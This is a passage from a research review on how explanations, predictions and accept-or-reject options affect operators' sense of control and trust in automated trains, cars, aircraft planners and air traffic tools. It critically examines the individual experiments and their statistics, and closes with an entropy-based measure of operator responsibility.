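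### Reasons and predictions in a train cab

Operators can't tell from a confidence figure why the machine recommends one option. In 2024, a simulator experiment at Southwest Jiaotong University in China tested fuller explanations on 32 people aged 20 to 23 who had trained as train drivers. The metro train cruised and slowed for stations automatically, while the participants drove it out of each station, worked the doors, watched the track and braked in an emergency.

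The researchers compared three displays based on the levels of the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model. The first showed what the train was doing and what the driver had to do. The second added reasons. For example, a driver told to brake would also see that the gap to the train ahead was shorter than the safe braking distance. The third added predictions, such as a warning five seconds before a change and a countdown until it was complete. Every participant drove for about half an hour with each display, in random order, and then rated their control on a seven-point scale.

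| Average result | State and instructions | Reasons added | Predictions also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated control (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 4.66 | 4.53 |
| Rated workload | 3.46 | 3.66 | 4.10 |
| Time to brake when told to slow down | 1.66 s | 1.68 s | 1.10 s |
| Time to brake when told to stop | 1.51 s | 1.43 s | 0.77 s |
| Time to brake for an object the system missed | 1.41 s | 1.39 s | 1.52 s |

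Giving reasons raised drivers' sense of control by about two-thirds of a point but barely changed how fast they braked. Predictions made drivers respond much faster to the system's instructions, as expected with advance warning, but did not raise rated control any further. When an object appeared on the track and the system gave no warning, none of the displays made a significant difference.

The researchers think the control rating was slightly lower with predictions because drivers were given too much information. Drivers spent almost twice as long looking at the third display as at the first, and were worse at answering questions about the current situation than with either of the other displays. In interviews, participants said they waited for the next instruction instead of looking for clues on the track. This could well make someone feel less in control, but the rating dropped by only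 0.13 points and was still half a point higher than with the simplest display.

The gain from adding reasons is more convincing. However, participants saw all three displays and could easily tell them apart, which may by itself have widened the differences between their ratings. They also did some of the driving themselves rather than only supervising. Some messages concerned their own actions, such as when to accelerate by hand, and knowing the reasons for these actions may have made them feel more in control of their own driving.

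### When the machine acts against the driver's wishes

An explanation can give the immediate purpose of an action or the larger goal behind it. In the motorway example, the immediate purpose is "moving right to reach the exit" and the larger goal is "avoiding the closed lane ahead". Pagliari and colleagues call these proximal and distal intentions, and argue that people need access to both to feel in control of something they do jointly with a machine.

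The 2026 preprint *Aligning Minds and Machines* reports a test of this idea in simulated autonomous driving. Participants either controlled the car themselves or worked with an AI system, which gave proximal reasons, distal reasons, both or none. Participants rated their control significantly lower when they worked with the AI. Explanations reversed part of this drop, and giving both kinds of reason together worked best.

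Explanations lost some of this benefit when the outcome did not match what participants had said they wanted. This limit is important because operators most need a sense of control when the machine is about to do something they disagree with, and even a good explanation is then a poor substitute for a say in the decision. For example, a driver who has asked to stay on the motorway may understand why the car is taking the exit and still feel overruled.

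### Explanations when control takes effect late

Some operators exert control only in advance, by setting priorities or rules that the machine later applies without further input. Earlier research on a simulated medical triage task found that people felt less in control when their decisions took effect only after a delay. The researchers suggested that the machine could explain the consequences of people's decisions to them.

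Zhang's (2022) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*, tested this suggestion with a simulated rescue robot. The 34 participants each played the leader of a rescue team and ranked the characteristics, such as severity of injuries, that should determine which victims were rescued first. The robot then used this ranking to choose whom to rescue. For half the participants, the robot also explained which victim it would rescue next, which characteristic had decided this, and whom it would have chosen under different priorities.

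The explanations helped participants follow the task. Participants who received them answered 41 per cent of the questions about the situation correctly, compared with 30 per cent in the group without explanations. On questions about what would happen next, the scores were 40 and 26 per cent. But the average control rating was almost the same in both groups, at 3.10 out of 5 with explanations and 3.12 without.

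This is surprising because participants who understood the situation better also tended to feel more in control (the correlation between the overall score and the control rating was 0.50). If better understanding made people feel more in control, an explanation that improved understanding should have increased that feeling too. A third factor may explain the correlation. For example, frequent players of computer games gave higher control ratings than the other participants, and people who are used to such tasks may both understand them better and feel more at ease.

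With only 17 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.45 to +0.41 points. Adjusted for the longer scale, the gain from giving reasons in the train simulator would be close to the upper end of that range.

Zhang's questionnaire may also have made an effect harder to detect. Only one of its five statements was directly about feeling in control of the system. The others were about whether participants could easily keep an overview, felt responsible for the victims, were comfortable with the decisions and agreed with the robot's choices. An explanation could raise some of these ratings and lower others. For example, it might make the task easier to follow but also reveal that the robot was about to make a choice the participant disliked.

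About three-quarters of the participants who received explanations agreed that these would help them set priorities next time. If so, such explanations could increase operators' actual control in later rounds by showing them how their rules work in practice, without making them feel more in control of the current round.

### Rationales that weaken ownership of a decision

Explanations can also reduce the feeling that a decision is one's own. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) gave 557 undergraduates, most of them studying business, ten scenarios about matters such as hiring and budgets, each with a recommendation from an AI system. Half the students saw only a brief statement of the recommendation, and the other half also saw six to eight bullet points of reasoning. After each scenario, they rated statements about, for example, whether they would have control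 over the final outcome and whether the decision would feel like theirs.

Students who saw the detailed reasoning gave an average autonomy rating of 3.73 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for those who saw only the brief statement. The difference is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The rating was lower with detailed reasoning in all six scenarios, but the difference was statistically significant in only two.

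Margondai and colleagues suggest that a long rationale makes the AI system look like an expert that has already done the analysis, so the human only has to approve the result. They also suggest that the reasons may anchor people's thinking and make disagreement harder, or that reading them makes the decision seem too complex to handle alone. The experiment did not test any of these possibilities. A further experiment could present the same bullet points as questions for the student to consider. If apparent authority is the problem, this should restore some of the lost autonomy without reducing the amount of reading.

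Students who scored high on openness to experience, a personality trait that includes intellectual curiosity, showed the reverse pattern, with ratings of 3.95 with detailed reasoning and 3.89 without. This 0.06-point gap is weak support for the proposal that systems should adapt their explanations to the user's personality, because the paper reports no significance test for it and it is one of many subgroup comparisons.

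The students were also not operators. They imagined making decisions that had no consequences, and no machine was about to act. The two groups later gave almost identical autonomy ratings when asked about working with AI in general (3.38 and 3.37), so any loss of ownership seems to have been limited to the individual decisions.

Reasons may have had opposite effects on the students and the metro drivers because their tasks differed. The students had a decision to make, and the bullet points did part of that work for them. The train was already following its own plan, so a line of text about the distance to the train ahead took no decision away from the driver. An operator who must approve a plan before the machine acts is in between, because the machine has done the planning but the operator still decides. A long rationale might then weaken the sense of ownership that the approval step is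 meant to preserve, whereas a short reason leaves more of the judgement to the operator.

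## Do explanations raise trust, and is the added trust deserved?

Designers often add explanations so that people will trust the machine enough to use it. Experiments with drivers, pilots and air traffic controllers suggest that explanations can raise trust, though not reliably. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether the extra trust was deserved, because researchers seldom varied how often the machine was right.

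### What the car is doing, and why

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) compared spoken messages played in a driving simulator just before the car braked automatically. One message described the action ("The car is braking"), another gave the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), and a third gave both.

Drivers most liked the message that gave only the reason for the car's action. They drove least safely with the message that only described the action and most safely with the message that combined the two, but the combined message gave them more negative feelings. A manufacturer that chose its messages by customer preference would therefore pick the reason alone and give up some safety.

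These drivers still had to drive, which may be why the content mattered so much. Drivers can learn where to look from "Obstacle ahead", while "The car is braking" describes something they are about to feel anyway. The combined message gives both pieces of information but takes longer to hear at a busy moment.

### Before or after the action

In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) suspected that timing explained why earlier driving studies disagreed about whether explanations raise trust. In one, drivers trusted a car more when it announced its manoeuvres in advance. In another, where the car explained its takeover requests only afterwards, drivers felt they understood the system better but did not trust it significantly more.

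To test timing directly, Du and colleagues put 32 people in a simulated car that did all the driving. Each participant went on four drives of six to eight minutes. On every drive the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as changing lanes or taking another route. The drives differed in what the car told its passenger:

- On one drive it gave no explanation.
- On another it explained each action seven seconds beforehand, for example "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead."
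- On another it explained within a second after acting.
- On another it explained beforehand and then asked for permission, and it did not act if the participant refused.

After each drive, participants rated the car on six qualities, including competence, predictability and reliability. These trust ratings were significantly higher with the advance explanation than on any of the other drives. The average rating across the advance and late explanations did not differ significantly from the rating for the silent car. Explanations therefore raised trust only when they came before the action.

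At the end of the session, participants also ranked the four drives by how much they trusted the car. As in the ratings, they placed the advance explanation above both silence and the late explanation, but this time not above the car that asked for permission. Du and colleagues suggest that the two measures captured different things, because the ratings covered qualities the researchers had chosen, while participants decided for themselves what trust meant when ranking the drives. The trust ratings also correlated strongly with how much people liked the car (0.78), so a high trust score may partly reflect a pleasant drive.

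The experiment has two other weaknesses. First, an advance explanation is also a warning, so a plain "changing lanes" seven seconds ahead, with no reason given, might have raised trust just as much. Second, the events differed between conditions, which may account for some of the difference in trust. For example, the drive with late explanations included a truck that had stopped abruptly, while the drive with advance explanations included an oversized vehicle for which the car slowed down.

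### Pilots who checked less

In the mid-2010s NASA was developing a planner that recommends where to land when an aircraft cannot reach its destination. To choose, it estimates the risk of each option from the weather, the runway, the terrain and the state of the aircraft. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues asked 12 airline pilots to use the planner from a simulated ground station. In each of six scenarios, a pilot had to find airports for six aircraft under time pressure.

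The pilots worked with three versions of the display. The simplest showed the recommended airport and runway with basic facts such as runway length. The next added the chance of landing at the first attempt, for example 55 per cent. The fullest also gave the reasons behind that figure for each phase of the flight. The best available option had at least an 80 per cent chance of success for half the aircraft, and between 40 and 65 per cent for the other half.

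The 12 pilots' trust rose with the amount of explanation and was highest when they could read the reasons. But they also checked the recommendations less when the display explained more. They opened the airport weather report or the approach chart for 62 to 65 per cent of the recommendations with the simplest display, compared with 28 to 44 per cent with the two fuller displays.

| Measure | Airport only | Chance of success added | Reasons also added |
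|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at alternatives, low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| Looked at alternatives, high-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |
| Pilots who accepted every recommendation, low-risk aircraft | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Pilots who accepted every recommendation, high-risk aircraft | 5 | 6 | 2 |

Sadler and colleagues write in their abstract that pilots agreed with the planner more often when it explained more, but their test found no significant effect of explanation on agreement, which was high throughout, at 73 to 95 per cent. For the high-risk aircraft, the number of pilots who accepted everything fell from six to two when the display added reasons. The results do support the findings that pilots trusted the planner more and checked its data less when it explained more. Pilots also looked at fewer alternatives, but only for the low-risk aircraft.

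Whether this is good depends on how often the planner errs. Suppose it picks an unsuitable airport in 1 of 20 cases, and pilots always notice when they open the weather report and the chart. If they check 65 per cent of recommendations, they miss 35 per cent of the bad ones, so 1.75 per cent of all diversions go to an unsuitable airport. If they check only 30 per cent, that share doubles to 3.5 per cent. If the planner never errs, pilots lose nothing by checking less and gain time for the other five aircraft.

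In the experiment, the planner always recommended the option that its own risk calculation ranked best. Because the experiment included no planted errors, the results cannot show whether pilots who skipped the check would have caught one, or whether they would still have trusted the planner afterward.

When pilots could see the planner's estimate of the chance of success, they searched for alternatives mostly where it was low, which looks sensible. Without the estimate, they searched equally often whether the chance was high or low. But if the planner worked from an old weather report and gave a dangerous approach a 95 per cent chance of success, the same display would discourage pilots from looking for alternatives.

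The reasons seem to have had little effect on what pilots looked at, because showing the chance of success alone reduced checking about as much as showing the reasons too. The reasons also did not fully convey how the planner worked. In an interview afterwards, one pilot suggested improving the planner with what was effectively the decision method it already used.

The drop in checking may also have causes other than trust. With the simplest display, pilots had to open the weather report to form any idea of the risk, so some of what the researchers counted as verification may have been ordinary information gathering. Opening the reports also took several menus, and many pilots asked for the display to show this information automatically. A more trusting pilot might still check if it took less effort.

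### Status, reasons and predictions on a soldier's display

Trust rose in only one group of the Army Research Laboratory's vehicle experiment, described earlier, but the scores Boyce and colleagues report are weak evidence that reasons build trust and predictions do not. Total scores on the questionnaire could range from 11 to 77.

| Display | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|
| Status only | 54.6 | 52.7 |
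| Status and reasoning | 57.2 | 60.7 |
| Status, reasoning and projections | 61.5 | 60.1 |

The two groups with fuller displays ended up with almost the same level of trust. The groups already differed before anyone had watched the vehicle, and the middle group gained more mainly because it started lower. Boyce and colleagues found no significant differences between any two displays. A second questionnaire, given before and after the session, showed no effect of the display on how trust changed. The study had 15 students per group, and the researchers regard it as closer to a pilot for later work.

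When asked which parts of the screen they had used, 11 students in the middle group named the coloured zones that showed hazards and advantages in the terrain. In the group with the fullest display, only three named the zones, 12 named the simple icons for the vehicle's current state, and nobody named the predictions. Most students in this group seem to have relied on the part they could read fastest. Experiments that compare displays with different content may therefore be comparing people who looked at much the same information.

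### Heat maps for air traffic controllers

In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (2024), Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested visual explanations of AI advice on 21 expert and student air traffic controllers. An algorithm proposed ways to keep aircraft from coming too close together. A plain display showed only the new routes and the instructions to give. A heat map added green areas where each aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would come into conflict with another. A storyboard showed the solution step by step, with an alternative and the latest safe moment to act.

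The type of display made no significant difference to trust, which the researchers measured with a single statement about feeling confident when using the tool. Students trusted the advice more than experts did, whichever display they used. Overall, participants found the plain display the most acceptable. All 11 experts preferred it, mainly because it let them decide faster. Six of the ten students wanted to use it in future, while three wanted the heat map and one wanted the storyboard.

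Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They report that, compared with the plain display, the heat map lowered controllers' mental workload, as estimated from electrical activity in the brain, and made them more willing to use the system. The effect on workload was small, accounting for less than two per cent of the variation in the measurements.

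The result on willingness from Cartocci and colleagues is hard to accept as it stands, because it differs from an earlier result by Hurter and colleagues that very probably came from the same participants. Both papers describe 21 people from the same French training school, with the same ages and the same mix of men and women. Both also combine the same two statements, about liking the interface and wanting to use the tool in future, into one score. Hurter and colleagues found significantly higher scores for the plain display than for the heat map. Cartocci and colleagues do not explain the difference, and their interviews, in which experts favoured the plain display, fit the earlier result better.

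In those interviews, controllers expressed limited trust in all the versions, and the experts wanted more explanation and training before they would rely on the algorithm. They wanted more explanation even though they had just rejected the displays that explained the most, because a heat map explains one solution and their doubts were about how the algorithm chooses. For example, experienced controllers sometimes spread small delays over several flights to avoid delaying any single flight too much, and they felt that the algorithm did not take this into account. Some participants thought the detailed displays would be more useful in training, where controllers have time to study them. Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli found in simulations with 34 controllers that a controller's response to an advisory also depends on how closely it matches their own way of working.

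### Signallers who know their system

People in these experiments used an unfamiliar machine for an hour or two. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed British railway signallers who had each worked with the same automation, Automatic Route Setting (ARS), for at least five years. ARS sets routes for trains according to the timetable and decides which goes first when trains run late. It doesn't show in advance which route it will choose. A signaller who expects a bad choice can set the route before ARS does or switch ARS off for part of the track.

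Balfe and colleagues watched 21 signallers at work, usually for one 90-minute session each, and recorded what each was doing every five seconds. The signallers also rated 19 statements about ARS. To allow for differences in traffic, the researchers compared signallers who worked at the same workstation and sorted them by how much they intervened.

The signallers who intervened least agreed more strongly that they trusted ARS and that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the statements about its competence. Understanding was the strongest dimension of trust in the sense that it best distinguished the signallers who intervened least from those who intervened more, although it was not the quality that signallers rated highest.

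Laboratory studies have usually found that reliability and competence matter most to trust. Balfe and colleagues suggest that operators of safety-critical systems can take reliability largely for granted, so other factors have more influence on their trust. A simpler explanation is that reliability varies more in experiments. When an experimenter makes a machine fail more often for some participants, reliability differs greatly between them, and trust differs accordingly. The signallers all used the same system, so its reliability could explain little of the difference in trust between them. Reliability may matter most when people compare a good system with a bad one, and understanding may matter most when everyone has the same system.

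This is thin evidence for a claim about real workplaces. The group that intervened most had only five signallers, and the group that intervened least had eight. The researchers made 57 comparisons, one for each of 19 statements and three kinds of activity, and about three would be significant by chance. They found nine, so the overall pattern is probably real, but any single difference could be due to chance. One signaller whom they observed at the same workstation on two smooth days intervened far more on one day than on the other.

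The study also cannot show that understanding the system led signallers to intervene less. The researchers asked signallers about their understanding but did not test it, and people who rarely intervene may simply assume that they understand the system. If understanding does reduce intervention, the signallers seem to have gained it through years of experience, since ARS gave no explanations, so a sentence of explanation on a screen may not have the same effect.

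Higher trust was associated with less supervision, as it was among the NASA pilots. Signallers who spent more time on things other than signalling found ARS easier to understand and were more confident that it was right when they were unsure about one of its decisions. Balfe and colleagues warn that this could lead to complacency, although every signaller kept monitoring and nobody left the desk for more than three minutes at a time.

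### Why an average trust score cannot show calibration

Overall, the signallers neither agreed nor disagreed that they trusted ARS, but they all agreed that it performed well in normal running and strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. If they were right about both, their trust was well calibrated. The overall score alone doesn't show this, because it would also be neutral if they had half-trusted the system in every situation.

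Comparing average scores between displays has the same problem. The invented figures below show trust on a seven-point scale for two versions of a diversion planner, one right 95 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. One explanation only persuades pilots, while the other helps them recognise bad recommendations.

| Display | Trust in the good planner | Trust in the poor planner | Average | Gap |
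|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.25 | 0.5 |
| Persuasive explanation | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.25 | 0.5 |
| Informative explanation | 5.5 | 3.0 | 4.25 | 2.5 |

An experimenter who tested only the good planner would see trust rise by one point with either explanation and could not tell the two explanations apart. Averaging the results over both planners would be more misleading, because the persuasive explanation would seem to work and the informative one would seem useless.

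To test calibration, researchers have to vary both the explanation and the system's reliability, then compare the gap in trust between more and less reliable systems under each explanation. Here the informative explanation widens the gap from 0.5 to 2.5 points, while the persuasive one leaves it unchanged. Statisticians call this difference between gaps an interaction. In Lee and See's terms, a wider gap means better resolution, since trust responds more strongly to a change in capability.

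The gap does not show whether trust is too high or too low overall, because nobody can say what score on a seven-point scale is appropriate for a planner that is right 60 per cent of the time. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking participants how often they think the system is right. Someone who answers 80 per cent for the poor planner overestimates its accuracy by 20 percentage points.

Participants also need enough experience with the system to judge how reliable it is, unless the researchers tell them. On a drive with three events, like those in Du's experiment, a car that acted correctly in only 60 per cent of events would still get all three right on about one drive in five (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.22). Those drivers would have no reason to trust it less than a more reliable car.

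The conclusion can also depend on the measure used. The 2023 dot experiment by Vantrepotte and colleagues came close to this design by varying both the system's reliability and whether participants saw its confidence. Showing the confidence figure improved calibration when measured by participants' agreement with the system's choices, but it also narrowed the gap in satisfaction between the worst and best systems.

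## Does being able to accept or reject a plan raise the sense of control and trust?

Unlike an explanation, an override option gives the operator a say in the decision. In the flight simulator described earlier, participants felt more in control when they pressed a button to engage a manoeuvre the computer had prepared than when they only watched. Most driving experiments also found that having a say in the plan raises the sense of control, but their evidence that it raises trust is much weaker.

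### Asking first, or acting unless stopped

In Du and colleagues' simulated car, asking for permission did not raise trust more than an advance explanation alone did, even though participants could refuse. Asking may make the car seem less certain, or it may annoy people.

Hock, Babel and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Opt-Out Permission Policies to Maximize the Use of Automated Driving*, tested management by exception in a driving simulator, where the plan was to switch on the automation. Nineteen students each drove through nine situations, such as traffic jams and junctions, where the car offered to take over. For six students, the automation started after a ten-second countdown unless they pressed a button to stop it. Seven others also saw a countdown, but they kept driving by hand unless they pressed a button to start the automation. The remaining six had only a start button and no countdown.

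Trust did not differ significantly between the three groups during or after the drives. It was high in all of them, and the groups were so small that only a very large difference could have been detected. A more serious problem is that students in the automatic-start group let the countdown run out in only 13 per cent of cases, about seven of 54, and usually pressed the start button before it ended. Because they mostly gave explicit consent, the experiment provides little evidence about how people come to trust a car that acts when they do not respond.

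The students found this version more persuasive, rating it 3.9 on a scale up to 7, compared with 2.7 for the version that stayed in manual driving and 2.0 for the version with a single button. Hock and colleagues also describe it as more patronising, but that difference was not statistically significant. Half the students in the group liked not having to decide.

The few problems that occurred were worrying. One student, approaching the end of a traffic jam at about 100 km/h, heard that the automation would start in ten seconds, thought it was already on, and had to brake hard to avoid a collision. Another was concentrating on a left turn, missed the announcement and was surprised when the car took over. Drivers can easily be wrong about who is driving when the handover needs no action from them. If they have to press a button, they at least know that they have handed over control.

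Being able to reject a plan may matter more for trust when people dislike what the automation does. Some evidence comes from outside transport. In *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023), Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues had 324 people use a simulated smart home online. In a typical conflict, the house switches off a light that the user has just switched on. Such conflicts reduced trust more at higher levels of automation than at lower ones. This is not surprising, since a house that only makes suggestions would not switch the light off without the user's agreement. Hock's students, by contrast, mostly wanted the automation, so they had little reason to value being able to reject it.

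### When the car needs the driver's judgement

Sometimes a car needs the driver's approval because the driver can see something its sensors cannot detect. In *Touch Screen Maneuver Approval Mechanisms for Highly Automated Vehicles*, Walch, Baumann and colleagues (2017) simulated a car whose sensors could not detect whether the opposite lane was free for overtaking. At a T-junction, the same car could pull out by itself but only very slowly. The 18 participants played a quiz on a tablet while the car drove, then had to check the traffic and approve the manoeuvre on a touch screen.

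In the simplest version, one tap started the manoeuvre. In another, participants first chose to overtake and then confirmed that the lane was free. In a third, the button stayed inactive for 3.5 to 6 seconds. Each participant tried every version in three situations. Fifteen of the 18 found the single tap clearest and closest to what they expected, but participants most often chose the confirmation step as suitable for overtaking. The extra steps did not significantly change workload or usability ratings.

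Participants approved a manoeuvre at the wrong moment six times in 162 drives, and two of these approvals led to a head-on collision. Four of the six occurred with the single tap, two with the delayed button and none with the confirmation step. Six cases are too few to show that confirmation is safer, but they do show that approval gave participants real power over the simulated car, which had no safety function to stop it from acting on a bad approval.

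After 79 per cent of the drives, participants said they would not have preferred to perform the manoeuvre manually, so most were content to make the decision and let the car do the driving. However, Walch and colleagues did not measure trust or the sense of control, and people can like an arrangement without feeling more in control.

### Choosing manoeuvres and sharing the wheel

*Adjustable Automation and Manoeuvre Control in Automated Driving* (Siebert, Radtke and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest evidence on the sense of control. In a simulator, 42 students drove by hand, watched an automated car drive, and directed the automated car with a joystick. The joystick let them start lane changes and overtaking, and set the gap to the vehicle ahead in 0.1-second steps. After each condition, they rated three statements on a five-point scale.

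| Average agreement | Driving by hand | Directing with the joystick | Watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in control of the situation | 3.48 | 2.50 | 1.52 |
| Could always intervene in time | 3.62 | 2.29 | 1.76 |
| Responsible if an accident happens | 3.45 | 3.14 | 2.12 |

The joystick restored about half of the sense of control that students lost when they only watched. It raised their sense of responsibility for the accident even more, to a level not significantly different from driving by hand. But they did not feel significantly more able to intervene in time than when they only watched.

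There is only weak evidence that students did not mistake the joystick for an emergency control, a result that Siebert and colleagues find reassuring. The rating for intervening in time rose by half a point, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.069), so a larger experiment might well find that people overestimate what the joystick can do.

Siebert's team told the students that the car recognised different joystick movements, but any movement away from the centre and back triggered the manoeuvre already planned for that situation. Students decided when the manoeuvre began and could have prevented it by leaving the joystick alone, but they did not choose which manoeuvre the car performed.

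The gap adjustment worked, so the higher ratings can't be credited to the sham alone. The students used it in six extra situations that were missing from the drive in which they only watched, and this real control over following distance may have produced some of the added feeling of control. They also used it to follow more closely than when driving by hand, so giving drivers a say in the car's behaviour does not necessarily make it safer. They may have followed more closely because the fine steps made it easy to stop just short of an uncomfortable distance.

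A driver can also stay involved while the car carries out an action. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) studied 24 drivers in a simulator. Meaningful human control is the principle that people should keep control over automated systems and remain responsible for what they do. The car held its speed at 50 km/h and steered past slower traffic on a two-way road. On every automated drive, it silently steered towards a motorcyclist, and the driver had to prevent the collision.

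George's team compared two ways of dividing the steering. In shared control, driver and car could turn the wheel at the same time, so each could detect the other's force. In traded control, the car stopped steering once the driver pushed the wheel hard enough, and gradually resumed after the driver had let go for more than a second. Drivers tended to rate their control, safety and trust higher with shared control, but felt similarly responsible in both modes. These comparisons were exploratory and not corrected for the number of tests, so they are only tentative evidence of a pattern.

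In principle, traded control gives the driver more authority, because a firm push removes the car's influence completely. But drivers complained that its handovers were abrupt and that readjusting afterwards took effort. In both modes, when steering forces opposed their intentions, some drivers felt that the car was taking control instead of sharing it.

George and colleagues expected drivers who reacted faster to the silent failure to feel more in control, but slower reactions went with higher ratings of control. Complacency could explain this, since people who feel in control may watch less closely. However, that explanation does not fit the finding that shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings. Another possibility is that late corrections have to be larger, and larger corrections feel more like control. Whatever the cause, a designer who judged the system only by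 drivers' ratings could favour conditions in which drivers act later to protect the motorcyclist.

### Optional buttons in a fully automated car

A fully automated car needs no help from its passengers, but they might trust it more if they could influence it. Avgousti, in *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, a 2025 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, studied this with 36 people in virtual reality. Everyone took three drives in the same order:

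1. On the first, the car drove without explanations or buttons.
2. On the second, participants had two buttons and instructions to try them as often as possible.
3. On the third and longest, they kept the buttons and the car also explained its actions, in speech for half the participants and in text for the other half.

One button made the car drive more cautiously, which usually meant slowing down for seven seconds. The other reversed the car's decision, stopping a moving car or making a stopping car continue. This gave passengers real control, including the ability to cause harm by making the car ignore an obstacle.

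Avgousti coded participants' comments about the buttons and found that 17 people viewed them positively. These participants rated their trust at 5.03 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.35 for the other 19, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.047). Avgousti concludes that the buttons significantly increased trust among people who liked them.

The comparison can't show that having the buttons raised trust, because all 36 participants had them. It shows only that people who liked the buttons more also trusted the car more. People who are at ease with automation may well both like the buttons and trust the car, and participants who said before the experiment that they were comfortable with automated systems did report more trust afterwards (a correlation of 0.48). Trust could also make people like the buttons, since a passenger who trusts the car can enjoy having them without worrying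 about when to press them.

Avgousti surveyed trust in the car only after the third drive, so there are no ratings from before the buttons appeared for comparison. The best evidence on the buttons themselves is participants' ranking of the three drives by comfort. Twenty-four participants ranked the drive with buttons alone above the drive with neither buttons nor explanations, and 12 ranked it below. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6.5 per cent of the time. The drive with buttons alone also came second, when participants were more used to the simulator, which may have made it more comfortable regardless of the buttons.

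Adding explanations had a clearer effect on the ranking, as 32 of the 36 participants preferred the third drive to the second. Again, the fixed order favours the later drive, and the instruction to press the buttons as often as possible may have made the second drive unpleasant. A better experiment would give buttons to a random half of the participants and measure everyone's trust after each drive.

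Even so, the participants' comments suggest that having a button could help passengers who don't press it. One participant told Avgousti that being able to step in was reassuring, though they almost never did. If this is common, counting button presses will underestimate the buttons' value to passengers.

### Why a small power may be enough

Research outside transport gives better support to the idea that an option can matter even if people barely use it. People often abandon a forecasting formula after seeing it make mistakes, even though such formulas usually predict more accurately than people do. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) suspected that people would accept an imperfect formula if they could correct it when they thought it was wrong.

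In their first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 school students had ranked on a mathematics test, on a scale of percentiles. They could earn up to five dollars for accuracy. A statistical model was available, and participants knew that it was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers randomly gave them different powers over it:

- Some had to choose between the model's forecasts, unchanged, and their own.
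- Some could move each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles if they chose to use it.
- Some could replace 10 of its 20 forecasts if they chose to use it.
- Some saw every forecast and could use it as much or as little as they liked.

Participants were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could modify it, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. In a second experiment, the size of the permitted change made little difference to whether participants chose the model. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the forecast but cared much less about how much they had. In a third experiment, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model forecast better than they did.

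If the model predicts the 60th percentile for a student and the participant believes the 75th is right, a participant who can't adjust the forecast must either accept what looks like a mistake or give up the model for all 20 students. A participant who can adjust it by up to 10 percentiles can enter 70. People's corrections often make a formula's forecasts worse, but the limit restricts the damage, so more people use the model with only a small loss of accuracy.

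Participants in these experiments could refuse the model altogether, while a train driver or pilot often has to work with whatever system is installed. Participants also made their forecasts without time pressure, and small errors mattered little, whereas a small adjustment to a lane change or a landing can be dangerous. Choosing a model shows reliance, which can rise without any change in trust, although the participants' better opinion of the adjustable model suggests that their attitude changed too. In the motorway example, the closest equivalent to adjusting the model is letting the driver take the detour one exit later. A driver who would have rejected the whole plan might accept it with that change.

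Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, tested whether having a say in the process has an effect even when it changes nothing. In this online study, also from outside transport, 181 people rated how well three applicants suited a job, saw a recommendation from a supposed AI system and then gave a final rating. One group could first set the system's priorities, such as how much work experience should count. The researchers had written all the recommendations in advance, so these settings didn't change them.

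The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice by dividing the change in their rating by the distance between their first rating and the recommendation. Someone who starts at 50, sees a recommendation of 70 and settles on 56 gives the advice a weight of 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3.

| Group | Average weight of advice | p-value against no added control |
|---|---|---|
| No added control | 0.06 | |
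| Participant sets the priorities | 0.30 | 0.023 |
| Colleague uses the system and gives the advice | 0.25 | 0.068 |
| Colleague has verified the advice | 0.33 | 0.011 |

The researchers made four comparisons, so they required a p-value below 0.0125 for significance. By that standard, only verification by a colleague significantly increased use of the advice. But the effect of setting the priorities was almost as large (0.24 compared with 0.27), so the experiment gives no good reason to think that verification works and adjustable priorities do not. The published test statistics also imply 187 participants instead of 181, and the results are so close to the threshold that a few more or fewer participants could change which ones are significant.

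The colleague and the AI system were both fictional, and the only significant increase came from telling people about a check that never took place.

### Measuring how much influence an operator has

Ratings and advice-taking cannot show whether an operator affects the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate the operator's contribution. They distinguish role responsibility, the duties a person has accepted, from causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to the result. For example, a driver may have a duty to supervise every manoeuvre but change almost none of them.

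The measure uses entropy, which expresses how uncertain an outcome is. For an outcome with two possibilities, of probability p and 1 − p, entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 1 when both possibilities are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. Let Z be what finally happens and Y everything the automated part of the system has sensed, worked out and done. The human's causal responsibility is then

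H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z),

which is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for an observer who knows everything about the machine's part. If the machine's part fully predicts the outcome, the human has contributed nothing of their own and the measure is 0. If it predicts nothing, the measure is 1.

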